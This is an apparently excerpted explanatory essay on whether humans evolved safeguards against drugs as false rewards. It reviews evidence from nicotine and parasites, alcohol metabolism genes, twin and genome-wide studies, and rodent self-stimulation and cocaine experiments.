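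The traditional figure for the lethal dose is probably too low, however. The pharmacologist Bernd Mayer traced it to doubtful nineteenth-century self-experiments and estimated in 2014 that a fatal dose is more than 500 milligrams. By that estimate, a smoker absorbs at most about 1/250 of a fatal dose from one cigarette, so the rarity of fatal overdoses among smokers doesn't require a precise mechanism. Nausea is enough, since 4 to 8 milligrams often makes people who aren't used to nicotine vomit. The steady blood levels are stronger evidence for a precise mechanism, but they too could result from a general brake, with sickness setting the upper limit and withdrawal the lower one.

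### Tobacco as a medicine for worms

A mechanism that permits some toxin intake would evolve only if the toxins did some good. The main benefit Hagen and colleagues suggest is that the toxins killed parasitic worms, which still infect more than a third of the world's population. Nicotine and arecoline, the main drug in betel nut, act on the nervous systems of worms, and some farmers use both to treat livestock. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein describe a parallel in the tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar that eats tobacco. Nicotine makes a healthy caterpillar less efficient at using its food. But a caterpillar in which a parasitic wasp has laid eggs does better with nicotine than without, presumably because the drug harms the wasp larvae more than it harms the caterpillar.

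The proposal predicts that infected people should use more of the drug and that treating their worms should reduce their use. Casey Roulette, Hagen and colleagues tested this in 2014 among the Aka, foragers of the Congo Basin who smoke heavily and have many worms. Among 206 men, those with more cotinine (a breakdown product of nicotine) in their saliva had fewer worms, which could mean that nicotine killed worms or that healthier men smoked more. The treatment experiment was more informative. Two weeks after receiving a deworming drug, men had lower cotinine levels than men who had received a placebo, as the hypothesis predicts. However, this is one study of one population, and a change in health could affect smoking in other ways.

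The same idea doesn't easily explain smoking in rich countries. Around 1965, more than 40% of American adults smoked, but few had worms. If the supposed mechanism matched nicotine intake to infection, most of these smokers should have lost interest. Sullivan and colleagues accept that smoking now does more harm than good in such populations, and they think the taste for it evolved under earlier conditions. But that makes modern smoking a mismatch after all.

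### Children, women and men

Hagen and colleagues also use the hypothesis to explain who takes drugs. Toxins can permanently damage a developing brain, so children should avoid them most strongly. In a survey of 85,052 users from several countries, almost nobody reported using tobacco, cannabis or cocaine before the age of 10, and almost all had started by 20. Blood tests support the reports about tobacco. Among 5,932 American children aged 3 to 10, 99.4% had cotinine levels of 10 nanograms per millilitre or less, compared with about 100 in a typical smoker. Nineteen per cent of these children lived with a smoker, so they could presumably have found cigarettes.

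Children love sugar, so their reward systems clearly work. If drugs simply exploit those systems, young children should like drugs too unless adults stop them. Hagen and colleagues therefore compare tobacco with coffee, which is legal for children. American children drink very little coffee and start in adolescence, much as with tobacco. This comparison is suggestive, but many parents do discourage coffee, and children get about as much caffeine from soft drinks as adults do. Children probably dislike coffee's bitter taste. They have more taste buds at the tip of the tongue than adults, are more sensitive to at least one standard bitter compound, and are especially wary of new foods between the ages of 2 and 6.

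Such a defence would fail when a drug doesn't taste bitter, and some street children do sniff glue well before adolescence.

Similar reasoning predicts that women should avoid drugs more than men do. In a typical hunter-gatherer society, a woman is pregnant or breastfeeding for much of the time between her late teens and late thirties, and toxins she consumes then could harm her child. More men than women smoke in nearly every country, and the difference isn't just due to underreporting. A Korean study that used cotinine to verify smoking found that 50.0% of men and 13.9% of women smoked. Women break down nicotine faster than men do, and this difference disappears around menopause. Many pregnant women also develop an aversion to tobacco, coffee or alcohol.

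Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. American women probably used opioids more than men did in the late nineteenth century, and in some countries the gap in smoking and drinking has narrowed in younger generations, much too fast for evolution to be the cause. In one experiment, pregnant women were less sensitive than others to the bitterness of caffeine. Hagen and colleagues consider the evidence on sex strong enough to propose their explanation but not to conclude that it is right. The age pattern is more uniform across countries and supports them better, but it is evidence that children are averse to toxins, and children who refuse a cigarette because it smells foul have not judged its rewards.

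### Alcohol in ripe fruit

Alcohol is an exception because it isn't a plant defence. Yeasts make it from sugar, often inside ripe fruit. The biologist Robert Dudley proposed in his "drunken monkey" hypothesis that fruit-eating primates evolved an attraction to alcohol because it helped them find ripe fruit and eat more of it. *Human Evolution and Dietary Ethanol* also predicts that small natural doses are beneficial. Fruit flies live longer with a little alcohol vapour than with none or with a lot, but nobody has tested whether low doses increase human reproduction.

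The hypothesis requires fruit to contain a meaningful amount of alcohol. Maro, Sandel and colleagues (2025), in *Ethanol ingestion via frugivory in wild chimpanzees*, measured the alcohol in about 500 ripe fruits from 20 species that chimpanzees eat in Uganda and Côte d'Ivoire. The average, weighted by how long the animals spend eating each species, was 0.32% by weight in Uganda and 0.31% in Côte d'Ivoire. Chimpanzees eat about 4.5 kilograms of fruit a day, so they would take in roughly 14 grams of alcohol. Allowing for their smaller bodies, that is equivalent to a 70-kilogram person having between two and three standard drinks.

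These are estimates from fruit samples and published diets, not measurements of what any chimpanzee absorbed. Intake would be above the average for an animal that sought out the more alcoholic fruits, and below it for one that avoided them. The alcohol is very dilute. A chimpanzee must eat about three kilograms of average fruit to get 10 grams of alcohol, the amount in about 30 millilitres of spirits, so its stomach would usually be full before it got drunk.

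Estimates for other fruits are higher. *Diet and the evolution of ADH7 across seven orders of mammals* gives a range of 0.5% to 8.1% for fruits that primates can eat. Whether primates choose the most alcoholic ones is less clear. *Tools to tipple* reports an objection from Katharine Milton, who surveyed field primatologists and concluded that primates rarely eat over-ripe fruit. In *Fermented fruits*, Dominy, Fannin and colleagues (2025) see growing evidence that fermented fruit is important to African apes.

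Genetic evidence gives a much older date. In *Hominids adapted to metabolize ethanol long before human-directed fermentation*, Carrigan, Uryasev and colleagues (2015) studied ADH4, an enzyme in the digestive tract that is one of the first exposed to swallowed alcohol. They inferred the enzymes of extinct primates from those of living species, made the ancient versions in the laboratory and tested what each could break down. The early versions broke down little alcohol. About 10 million years ago, a single mutation in an ancestor of humans, chimpanzees and gorillas made the enzyme about 40 times as effective at breaking it down. According to *The Promise of an Evolutionary Perspective of Alcohol Consumption*, the enzyme had previously acted mainly on compounds such as geraniol, which protect leaves from being eaten.

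Carrigan and colleagues connect the mutation with a move to the ground, where apes could find fallen, fermenting fruit. Maro and colleagues found no difference in alcohol content between fruit species that chimpanzees usually eat on the ground (0.27%) and those they usually eat in the trees (0.26%). But they excluded mouldy or ageing fruit, so the comparison hardly tests Carrigan's idea about fermenting fruit. Carrigan told Scientific American that he thought ethanol was probably "a second-choice item", which apes consumed when better fruit was scarce.

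The enzyme shows that alcohol was common enough in the diet for an ability to digest it to be useful. It doesn't show that our ancestors enjoyed it. The aye-aye, a lemur, evolved the same mutation independently and prefers stronger alcohol in choice tests, but so does the slow loris, which lacks the mutation. Liking alcohol and being able to digest it are evidently separate traits. Both could also evolve without any counterfeit reward. Alcohol contains more calories per gram than sugar, and in fruit it comes with sugar, so an ape that enjoyed it was usually getting a meal. (Later mutations in other alcohol-processing genes, ADH1B and ALDH2, make drinking unpleasant for some people.)

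### What the dates establish

The archaeological dates are much more recent than the genetic ones. The table lists finds that Sullivan and Hagen reviewed in 2002, a later discovery of charred tobacco seeds in Utah, the dates that Maro and colleagues give for fermentation, and the dates of some modern inventions. A generation counts as 25 years.

| Drug or method | Early evidence | Generations ago |
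|---|---|---|
| Betel nut | Remains about 13,000 years old in Timor | About 520 |
| Tobacco | Charred seeds about 12,300 years old in Utah | About 490 |
| Controlled fermentation | 9,000 to 13,000 years ago in China and the Middle East | 360 to 520 |
| Coca | Domesticated in the Andes by 7,000 years ago | About 280 |
| Purified morphine | Early nineteenth century | About 9 |
| Injection by syringe | 1850s | About 7 |
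| Heroin on sale | 1898 | About 5 |

Nesse and Berridge wrote that hundreds of generations of exposure would probably produce resistance to a drug's attraction and harm. Humans have been exposed to the plants in the table for that long, but not to the pure drugs.

The earliest dates for drug use may be too late or too early. Leaves and smoke seldom leave traces, so people may have chewed or smoked plants long before the first finds. Aboriginal Australians were using pituri, a nicotine-rich shrub, when Europeans arrived. Their ancestors had lived in Australia for at least 40,000 years, but nobody knows when the habit began. But a seed or nut at a campsite does not prove that anyone took it as a drug. *Ferment in the family tree* (Dominy, 2014) also finds little evidence of deliberate fermentation before about 10,000 BCE.

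Exposure was also local. Before 1492, nobody in Europe or Africa had chewed coca, and most of humanity had never encountered tobacco. Hagen and colleagues concede that human exposure to nicotine is evolutionarily new, but they rely on its similarity to the many other plant toxins that people did eat. That argument works for bitterness and liver enzymes but is less persuasive for reward, because most of those other toxins aren't pleasurable.

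The boundary between plants and pure drugs is somewhat blurred. Sullivan and Hagen point out that people traditionally chew coca, tobacco and betel nut with lime or ash. The alkali frees the active compound, which passes through the lining of the cheek into the blood without first going through the liver. Coca chewers in South America chew about 50 grams of leaves a day, containing about 0.4 grams of cocaine. One tobacco species that indigenous Americans used contained up to 8% nicotine, compared with about 1.5% in commercial tobacco.

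These examples show that people took substantial doses before modern chemistry. But someone who chews coca absorbs cocaine gradually over hours, while smoking or injecting it brings it to the brain within seconds, and a fast rise produces a much stronger high. People in the Americas commonly smoked tobacco before Columbus, so Europeans did not invent fast delivery. Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein think people could have used such methods for more than 100,000 years. The methods are simple enough, but there is no direct evidence that anyone used them that long ago.

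Sullivan and colleagues accept that heroin may be a real mismatch, but they object to basing a general theory on it because so few people use it. In a 2004 American survey, 0.2% of people had used heroin in the past year, compared with 34% for tobacco. This is a fair objection to a general theory of drug use, but it matters less for counterfeit reward. Heroin gives intense pleasure with little benefit, so it tests a safeguard better than a first cigarette, which makes most people feel ill.

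### Drugs as instruments

Early drug use may not have been a response to false reward. Müller and Schumann (2011), in *Drugs as instruments*, start from the fact that most regular users of psychoactive drugs never become addicted. They propose that people learn to deliberately change their mental state to do something else better. Someone might drink to talk more easily at a party, or take a stimulant to stay awake on a night shift. Selection would have favoured flexible learning about what to consume, not an appetite for any particular drug, so their proposal doesn't depend on when drug use began.

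Historical accounts fit this description. A nineteenth-century observer wrote that Aboriginal Australians never made long marches without pituri, which dulled fatigue and hunger. Betel chewers in Micronesia told Sullivan that they chewed for energy, much as they would eat food. Sullivan and Hagen speculate that such plants might even have replaced brain chemicals that the body makes from scarce nutrients. A traveller who gets home because pituri kept him walking has gained a real benefit. But the drug has not fed him, and if he repeatedly takes it instead of looking for food, the relief from hunger becomes counterfeit. A fixed aversion to the leaf would prevent this, but it would also keep him from using the leaf when it helps.

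### Detecting poison and checking pleasure

Bitter taste, the defence that plants have certainly favoured in animals, is more general than sark's "distaste for substance X". Humans have about 25 working genes for bitter taste receptors, compared with three for sweet and savoury tastes, and some of the bitter receptors respond to up to a third of known bitter compounds. They can detect a toxin that no ancestor tasted, because new toxins often resemble old ones chemically.

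The body's defenses against poison, such as bitter taste and nausea, respond to signs that a substance is likely to be toxic, not to whether the pleasure it gives is justified. Quinine tastes very bitter and gives no pleasure, yet it cures malaria. A sweetener without calories tastes pleasant, so these defenses don't reject it. Injected heroin bypasses taste. It can still cause nausea, but the nausea often fades with repeated use while the craving remains.

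The neurotoxin regulation hypothesis would not make this defence a general safeguard even if it were entirely true. In an ancestor with worms, the satisfaction of chewing a nicotine-bearing plant would have accurately signalled a benefit, so there would have been no counterfeit reward to reject. A smoker without worms gets the same satisfaction without that benefit, and neither taste nor nausea detects the difference.

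## What genes show about protection against drugs

The clearest human aversion to a single drug is to alcohol. About 560 million people, or 8% of the world's population, carry a gene variant that makes them feel ill when they drink, according to *Aldehyde Dehydrogenase, Liver Disease and Cancer*. To find out whether any genes protect against drugs in general, geneticists have studied why people who are addicted to one drug are often addicted to others.

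### The flushing reaction

The liver breaks down alcohol in two main steps. Enzymes called alcohol dehydrogenases turn the alcohol into acetaldehyde, which is toxic, and aldehyde dehydrogenases then turn the acetaldehyde into acetate, which is much less toxic. The second step normally keeps up with the first, so hardly any acetaldehyde reaches the blood. If the first step speeds up or the second slows down, acetaldehyde builds up and causes a flushed face, nausea and a racing heart.

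A variant of the gene ADH1B, called 48His (47His in older papers), speeds up the first step in breaking down alcohol. Edenberg (2007), in *The Genetics of Alcohol Metabolism*, reports that the usual enzyme converts at most about 4 molecules of alcohol a minute and the fast version about 350. Other enzymes also break down alcohol, so the liver as a whole speeds up much less. Edenberg's rough calculation is that a man with two copies of the fast variant can break down alcohol almost eight times as quickly as a man with none.

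A variant of ALDH2 blocks the second step by changing a single amino acid, which leaves the enzyme almost inactive. One copy is enough, because each enzyme consists of four subunits and a person with one normal and one faulty gene makes few enzymes in which all four work. Even a small drink then raises acetaldehyde from a nearly undetectable level to one that causes severe flushing and nausea. Doctors prescribe disulfiram (Antabuse), which causes the same reaction to alcohol, to discourage people with alcoholism from drinking.

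Both variants greatly reduce the risk of alcohol dependence. The usual measure is the odds ratio, which here is the odds of dependence among people with a variant divided by the odds among people without it. *Biology, Genetics, and Environment* gives these results from a meta-analysis of Asian samples:

| Variant | Odds ratio for alcohol dependence |
|---|---|
| One copy of inactive ALDH2 | 0.22 |
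| Two copies of inactive ALDH2 | 0.12 |
| One copy of fast ADH1B, with normal ALDH2 | 0.26 |
| Two copies of fast ADH1B, with normal ALDH2 | 0.20 |

The effects of the two variants combine. Edenberg reports that Chinese men with one inactive ALDH2 copy had an odds ratio of 0.33 if they had no fast ADH1B copy and 0.05 if they had at least one.

Having two inactive copies of the ALDH2 gene seems to prevent alcoholism almost completely. *Combinations of alcohol-induced flushing with genetic polymorphisms of alcohol and aldehyde dehydrogenases* compared 3,721 Japanese men who had alcohol dependence with 610 who did not. Forty-two of the men without dependence had two inactive copies. If the variant made no difference, about 256 of the men with dependence should have had them too, but none did.

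One copy gives weaker protection, and how much it protects depends on how much other people drink. In 1979, 2.5% of Japanese alcoholics carried the inactive variant, and by 1992 the figure was 13%. The population's genes could not have changed in 13 years, so Edenberg attributes the increase to heavier drinking in Japan. The reaction can also fade. In the Japanese comparison, 553 male patients said they used to flush but no longer did. Compared with men who still flushed, men who had stopped flushing had about 15 times the odds of dependence, and men who had never flushed had about 18 times the odds. Heavy drinking may itself weaken the reaction, so the fading could be a result of dependence as well as a cause.

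Like bitter taste, the flushing reaction doesn't depend on whether a drink benefits the drinker. A hungry person who needed the calories in a bowl of weak beer would flush just as much as someone drinking to get drunk.

### Why the variants spread

Inactive ALDH2 is common in East Asia and almost absent in people of European or African descent. In one sample of 4,018 Han Chinese adults, 28.67% had one copy and 2.66% had two. Fast ADH1B is more widespread. *Genetic variants in ALDH1B1 and alcohol dependence risk* puts its frequency at 19% to 91% in East Asians, 10% to 70% in West Asians and at most 10% in other populations.

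Farming is a common explanation for this pattern. Peng, Shi and colleagues (2010), in *The ADH1B Arg47His polymorphism in East Asian populations*, tested 2,275 people from 38 populations in China. Fast ADH1B became rarer from east to west, and its frequency correlated strongly (r = 0.769) with how long each region had grown rice. They dated the variant to 7,000–10,000 years ago. People with surplus rice could brew alcohol, and the variant might have spread because it kept them from drinking too much.

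A correlation like this could also arise without selection, if rice farmers happened to carry the variant with them as they spread. The DNA around the variant is better evidence of selection. A variant that spreads quickly carries a long stretch of neighbouring DNA with it, because reshuffling between generations has had little time to break the stretch up. In a Han Chinese sample where fast ADH1B had a frequency of 71%, *Distinguishing between Selective Sweeps from Standing Variation* put the probability that it had spread by chance at about one in 100 million. The stretches differ between East and Southwest Asia, so selection evidently favoured the variant separately in each region.

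It is much less clear that selection favoured the variant because it prevents alcoholism. *Recent Selection on a Class I ADH Locus Distinguishes Southwest Asian Populations* (2018) considers this unlikely and treats the cause as unknown. Alcoholism could be the cause only if heavy drinking was common in early farming villages and left drinkers with fewer surviving children. Drinking in pregnancy could have had that effect. Edenberg notes that another fast variant of ADH1B, found mainly in people of African descent, is associated with protection against fetal alcohol syndrome, but protection today doesn't prove that either variant spread for this reason.

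The dates are another difficulty. *Exploring the genetic diversity of the Japanese population* (2023) cites an estimate that selection on ADH1B began before Japan's Jomon period, which started around 16,000 years ago, and that selection on ALDH2 began about 8,000 years ago. If the first date is right, rice wine cannot have started the spread of fast ADH1B, although it may have sped up that spread later.

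Li, Gu and colleagues (2008) found that selection on ADH1B also varied between ethnic groups within East Asia (*Ethnic Related Selection for an ADH Class I Variant within East Asia*). *High diversity and no significant selection signal of human ADH1B gene* reports no significant sign of selection in Tibet. Tibetans traditionally brew barley beer, so drinking alone doesn't obviously explain the pattern. But barley farming reached the high plateau late, perhaps too late for selection to leave a clear trace.

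Another hypothesis is that acetaldehyde in the blood protected rice farmers from parasites. Carriers would then have benefited from acetaldehyde when they drank, and the nausea would be a side effect. The flushing reaction would still deter drinking today, but selection would not have favoured it for that reason, contrary to the usual interpretation.

### How fast selection can work

An idealised calculation shows how long a narrow aversion might need to spread. Suppose that each copy of a variant gives its carrier a 2% advantage in surviving offspring. In a large population with no migration, the ratio of the variant to its alternative grows by about 2% each generation. The number of generations it takes to go from frequency p₀ to frequency p₁ is roughly

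t = ln[p₁(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p₁))] / s

where s is the advantage per copy. To rise from 1% to 50%, the ratio must grow from 1:99 to 1:1, a factor of 99. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, and dividing this by 0.02 gives about 230 generations, or roughly 6,400 years at 28 years each.

For comparison, *Positive selection acts on regulatory genetic variants in populations of European ancestry* cites an estimated s of 0.0161 for the variant that lets many adults digest milk. It estimates a much larger s, 0.1, for several variants that affect ALDH2 activity in Europeans. One of these also alters SH2B3, a nearby immune gene, so infection may have driven selection there. The table applies the formula to these values and to a smaller one.

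| Advantage per copy | Generations from 1% to 50% | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 919 | 25,700 |
| 1.61% (adult milk digestion) | 285 | 8,000 |
| 2% | 230 | 6,400 |
| 10% (European ALDH2 variants) | 46 | 1,300 |

Real variants usually start below 1%. By the same formula, a variant with a 2% advantage that begins as a single copy among 10,000 people needs about 265 further generations to reach 1%. It has only about a 4% chance of escaping random loss in its first few generations. These estimates also assume that people with one copy benefit. If only people with two copies had the 2% advantage, the rise from 1% to 50% would take more than 5,000 generations, because hardly anyone has two copies while a variant is rare.

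By these figures, a variant that was already present could have become common since farming began, but the time since chemists first purified morphine is far too short. In the nine generations since then, a 2% advantage would raise a variant's frequency from 1% to only about 1.2%. For the variant to reach 50%, each copy would have to increase the number of surviving offspring by about two thirds.

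The calculation also assumes that one mutation is enough to provide protection. This is realistic for ALDH2, since a single change can disable an enzyme. A general safeguard would probably need many genetic changes, each useful by itself, so it could take far longer to evolve.

### Nicotine and CYP2A6

Genes also affect smoking, but in a different way. The liver enzyme CYP2A6 breaks down about 80% of the nicotine a smoker absorbs, according to *Genetic Basis of Tobacco Use Disorder* (2026). People with less active versions keep nicotine in their blood for longer after each cigarette. *Distribution of polymorphic variants of CYP2A6 and their involvement in nicotine addiction* lists many studies finding that they smoke fewer cigarettes, take fewer puffs from each and smoke for fewer years. *CYP2A6 Polymorphisms May Strengthen Individualized Treatment for Nicotine Dependence* reports that these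 slow metabolisers are 1.7 times as likely as others to quit or stay abstinent.

Smokers tend to keep their nicotine level steady, so those who clear nicotine slowly can wait longer before the next cigarette, and their withdrawal is probably milder. Smoking is no less rewarding for them, and if anything, the reward from each cigarette lasts longer.

It isn't certain that slow metabolism protects people from addiction. In some studies described in *Variation in CYP2A6 Activity and Personalized Medicine*, slow metabolisers scored lower on the standard test of nicotine dependence, but other studies found no difference. The score depends heavily on the number of cigarettes smoked, so a low score may partly reflect slower clearance of nicotine. According to the 2026 review, slow metabolisers even have a greater risk of becoming dependent. In *Genetic Variants in Smoking-Related Genes in Two Smoking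 Cessation Programs*, slow metabolisers smoked more cigarettes a day than other participants, but everyone in that study had sought help to quit.

CYP2A6 belongs to the family of enzymes that Sullivan and Hagen use as evidence of a long history of eating toxic plants. An efficient version removes plant toxins such as nicotine quickly. This helps someone who has eaten a poisonous leaf, but it brings a smoker's next craving sooner, so the same defence can encourage people to take more of the drug.

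### Liability shared between drugs

If humans had a general safeguard that worked better in some people than in others, a person with a weak one should be vulnerable to many drugs. Twin studies can test whether some of the same genes affect vulnerability to different drugs. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. If alcohol dependence in one twin predicts drug dependence in the other better in identical pairs than in fraternal pairs, researchers usually conclude that some of the same genes affect both kinds of dependence. This conclusion assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments in ways that affect dependence.

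Miller, Bogdan and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized genetic liability to substance use disorders*, put the heritability of substance use disorders at about 50%, with estimates from 30% to 80%. Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences. Poore, Chatzinakos and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate genetic analyses of 2.2 million individuals*, cite twin estimates that genes affecting the risk for several drugs account for as much as 74–80% of the genetic influence on alcohol use disorder and 62–74% of that on other substance use disorders.

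Opioids may be an exception. *Genetics of substance use disorders* cites a twin study by Tsuang and colleagues in which genes specific to opioids explained 38% of the variation in opioid addiction. If total heritability is about 50%, those genes account for most of the genetic influence. The same review reports little evidence of genes specific to cocaine.

The genetic overlap between drugs is larger for addiction than for use. In twins, the genetic correlations between using alcohol, tobacco and cannabis were 0.14 to 0.31, while those between problem use of these drugs were 0.56 to 0.62. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the genetic influences were identical.) A safeguard that acted after the first few doses could produce this difference, but so could poor self-control, which matters more once someone is trying to cut down.

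Genome-wide association studies compare DNA from very large numbers of people at millions of points to find places, or loci, where people with a disorder more often have a particular variant. Hatoum and colleagues (2023), in *Multivariate genome-wide association meta-analysis of over 1 million subjects*, combined results on problematic alcohol and tobacco use, cannabis use disorder and opioid use disorder. Their samples included 1,025,550 people of European descent and 92,630 of African descent. They found 19 independent variants linked to a general addiction factor, as well as 9 loci specific to alcohol, 32 to tobacco, 5 to cannabis and 1 to opioids. One of the genes linked to the general factor was PDE4B, which suggests that dopamine regulation plays a part. A 2024 preprint by Lai, Zhang and colleagues, *Genome-wide meta-analyses of cross substance use disorders*, which also included people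 of Latino ancestry, identified 45 shared loci.

Poore and colleagues used data from 2,219,357 people and added six other traits, including attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), willingness to take risks, age at first sex and number of sexual partners. A model with one factor behind all ten traits yielded 708 loci. In a second model, they separated addiction from a factor they call behavioural disinhibition, and the genetic correlation between the two was 0.87. Squaring this figure suggests the two factors share about three quarters of their genetic variance.

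The remaining genes, which are specific to each drug, mostly affect how the body handles that drug. For alcohol they include ADH1B and related genes, and for tobacco they include genes for the receptors that nicotine binds to. Poore and colleagues linked 21 genes specifically to problematic drinking. Earlier research had linked 13 of these to substance use, all of them only to alcohol.

The known variants predict little about any individual. Poore and colleagues scored each person by adding up their variants from the one-factor model. In one American sample, the score explained from 1.6% of the variation in cannabis use disorder to 3.3% in alcohol use disorder. In another, it explained 3.1% for alcohol and 7.1% for tobacco. *The genetic landscape of substance use disorders* estimates that all the common variants measured in such studies account for 5.6–10% of the variation in alcohol use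 disorder, far below the 50% estimated from twin studies. Rare variants may explain some of the gap, and twin studies may overestimate heritability.

The balance between shared and specific genes also depends on which population is studied. Poore and colleagues included only people of European ancestry, who almost never carry inactive ALDH2. A similar study in Japan would include carriers of inactive ALDH2, the strongest known genetic protection against alcoholism, so genes specific to alcohol would presumably account for more of the risk.

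### Why shared liability is not a safeguard

Twin and genome-wide studies explain differences between people, but an evolved trait can vary little from person to person. Genes give people five fingers on each hand, yet the heritability of finger number is low because most people with fewer have had an accident. Similarly, a safeguard that worked equally well in everyone would contribute nothing to the heritability of addiction, so these studies can't rule one out.

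Genetic studies cannot establish that a general safeguard exists merely by finding that vulnerability to different drugs runs in the same families. Impulsivity would have this effect, and so would differences in dopamine signalling that make every reward more attractive. An inherited weakness resembling colour blindness, in which mutations disable a mechanism that most people have, would be stronger evidence. People with a defective safeguard should be unusually drawn to drugs and other counterfeit rewards but have an ordinary interest in food, sex and company.

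The genetic variants that raise the risk of addiction also tend to go with earlier sex and more sexual partners. For most of human history sex could lead to children, so these variants are also linked to pursuing a reward that was often genuine. The shared liability therefore looks more like weak inhibition or a strong attraction to rewards in general than a failure to recognise false ones. This evidence is not conclusive, because drug use can itself lead to more sexual partners.

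*Etiological Development of Alcohol Use and Dependence From Adolescence to Midlife* describes "addiction resistance", an idea from Kendler and Myers that is the closest thing to general protection in this literature. Some people are less dependent than their consumption would predict, and this difference is partly heritable. But this resistance applies only to people who already use the substance. A heavy drinker who never becomes dependent has still accepted the reward, and their body may simply adapt less to alcohol.

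Geneticists disagree about whether disinhibition explains all of the shared liability. Miller and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because an earlier analysis still found the general addiction factor after accounting for substance use, risk-taking and other psychiatric disorders. Poore and colleagues think most of the risk comes through disinhibition. Their figure of 0.87 may exaggerate the overlap, because two of their six measures of disinhibition were whether people had ever smoked regularly and whether they had ever tried cannabis. Differences in a safeguard could still account for some of the remaining liability, but Poore and colleagues found only three genes unique to the addiction factor, too few to suggest what mechanism they belong to.

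## Experiments with animals

Geneticists have not found a mechanism that checks rewards, but such a mechanism would affect behaviour even if nobody knew which genes produced it. Since nobody can warn a rat about drugs, a rat that tries a drug and then leaves it alone must be responding to its own experience. However, laboratory animals usually live in bare cages with little to do except press a lever, so they may take a drug mainly because nothing better is available.

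### Pressing a lever for brain stimulation

An electric current in the brain is about as pure a counterfeit reward as an experimenter can make, because nothing changes outside the animal's head. James Olds and Peter Milner reported in 1954 that rats would work for it. They implanted electrodes in the brains of 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever that turned on the current for up to half a second. The four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, spent 75% to 92% of their time pressing the lever. When Olds and Milner disconnected the current, the time spent pressing fell to between 6% and 21%. One rat pressed the lever more than 7,500 times in 12 hours.

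In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy made rats choose between electrical brain stimulation and food. The rats had one hour a day in a box with a lever for each, and no food at any other time. Those with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the hour stimulating themselves that they starved, while those with septal electrodes ate enough to live. The starvation was partly due to the time limit. A year earlier, Valenstein and Beer had let rats stimulate themselves around the clock for weeks with food always available, and those rats ate, slept and kept up their weight. But they also kept stimulating themselves, despite thousands of chances to learn that no benefit followed.

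Electrodes excite every nerve cell near their tips. Optogenetics is more selective, because researchers make one type of cell sensitive to light and switch it on with a laser. Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues used this method on dopamine neurons in the midbrain (*Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, 2013). Mice readily learned to press a lever for the laser, and they did not become satiated as they do with food, so at least one general limit on reward-seeking was missing. Ilango, Kesner and colleagues found that mice soon stopped pressing once the laser no longer came on (*Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, 2014). Mice evidently notice when a reward signal disappears, but that does not mean they notice when a signal brings no benefit.

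Self-stimulation experiments may not be decisive evidence against a general safeguard. If the brain checks a reward before dopamine neurons fire, stimulating those neurons directly with a laser or electrode would bypass the check. However, a safeguard that used delayed evidence, such as weight loss, could still have stopped the starving rats.

### Fat against dopamine

Pascoli, Python and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioned accumbal dopamine transients forecast individual preference for drug versus natural rewards*, gave mice a choice between a drop of fat solution and an artificial reward, either intravenous cocaine or laser stimulation of dopamine neurons. The mice were not short of food. They first learned about each lever separately. A light or sound signaled the lever, and a single press delivered the reward five seconds later. Then both levers appeared together, and the mice could press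 only one.

| Alternative to fat | Mice | Preferred fat | No clear preference | Preferred the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief stimulation (2 bursts) | 68 | 27 | 28 | 13 |
| Long stimulation (30 bursts) | 27 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| Long stimulation with a risk of shock | 27 | 18 | 0 | 9 |
| Cocaine, 0.75 mg per kg | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Cocaine, 1.25 mg per kg | 49 | 22 | 0 | 27 |

More mice preferred the artificial reward when it was stronger. Thirty bursts of stimulation provide no more food than two, so an animal that checked for a real benefit would have no reason to accept thirty more readily. A weak safeguard might work against two bursts and fail against thirty, but the results for brief stimulation can be explained without one, because a drop of fat could be more rewarding than two bursts.

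If a safeguard worked slowly, longer experience should turn mice against the laser. Pascoli and colleagues gave 29 mice at least 500 more trials over a month, still with brief stimulation. Twenty preferred fat both before and after. The other nine, which had no clear preference, moved slightly towards fat. A slow safeguard would cause a shift in this direction, but the shift was small and the statistical evidence for it was weak.

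The mice came from a nearly uniform genetic line, so inherited differences are unlikely to explain why some preferred fat and others the laser. Their preferences were only weakly related to how much dopamine the laser released. The dopamine response to the light or sound that signaled each reward was a better predictor, presumably because it reflects the value a mouse had learned to expect.

### Persistence despite shocks

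In another part of the study, 124 mice could press for long stimulation with no fat on offer, but every third stimulation carried a risk of a half-second electric shock to the feet. Seventy-two largely stopped and 52 persisted. A smaller minority persisted in an earlier cocaine experiment from the same laboratory. Pascoli, Hiver and colleagues (2022), in *Cell-type specific synaptic plasticity in dorsal striatum*, trained 35 mice to press three times for each infusion, then added a shock to every third infusion, with a warning light. Eight mice persisted and 27 stopped. The two groups had taken similar amounts of cocaine before the shocks began.

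Mice that stop under these conditions may be avoiding pain rather than detecting a false reward. Pressing the lever now hurts, and a mouse might well give up food for the same reason. Differences in how mice respond to danger could also explain why some stop and others persist. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, found the same division among male mice working for laser stimulation. The superior colliculus, a midbrain region involved in fleeing and freezing, reacted less to the shock in mice that persisted. Suppressing this region in mice that had stopped made them more resistant to the shocks, and activating it in persistent mice reduced their self-stimulation.

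### Drugs without limit

In 1985 Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise let small groups of rats inject themselves with heroin or cocaine at any time for 30 days. The rats on heroin gradually increased their dose over the first two weeks, but they kept grooming themselves and maintained their weight. The rats on cocaine alternated between binges and short breaks, stopped grooming and lost up to 47% of their body weight. Thirty-six per cent of the rats on heroin died, compared with 90% of those on cocaine.

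This is hard to reconcile with an effective general safeguard in rats. The cocaine was clearly harming them, and they had food and were free to stop. But they had very little else to do. Cocaine also suppresses appetite and sleep, so it may have weakened the bodily signals that a safeguard would use.

In 2004, Véronique Deroche-Gamonet, David Belin and Pier Vincenzo Piazza looked for differences among 58 rats that had worked for cocaine in daily sessions for about three months. They measured how much each rat tried to get cocaine when a signal showed that none was available, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it carried on despite shocks. A rat met a criterion if it scored in roughly the top third on that measure. Ten rats, or 17%, met all three criteria, and 24 met none.

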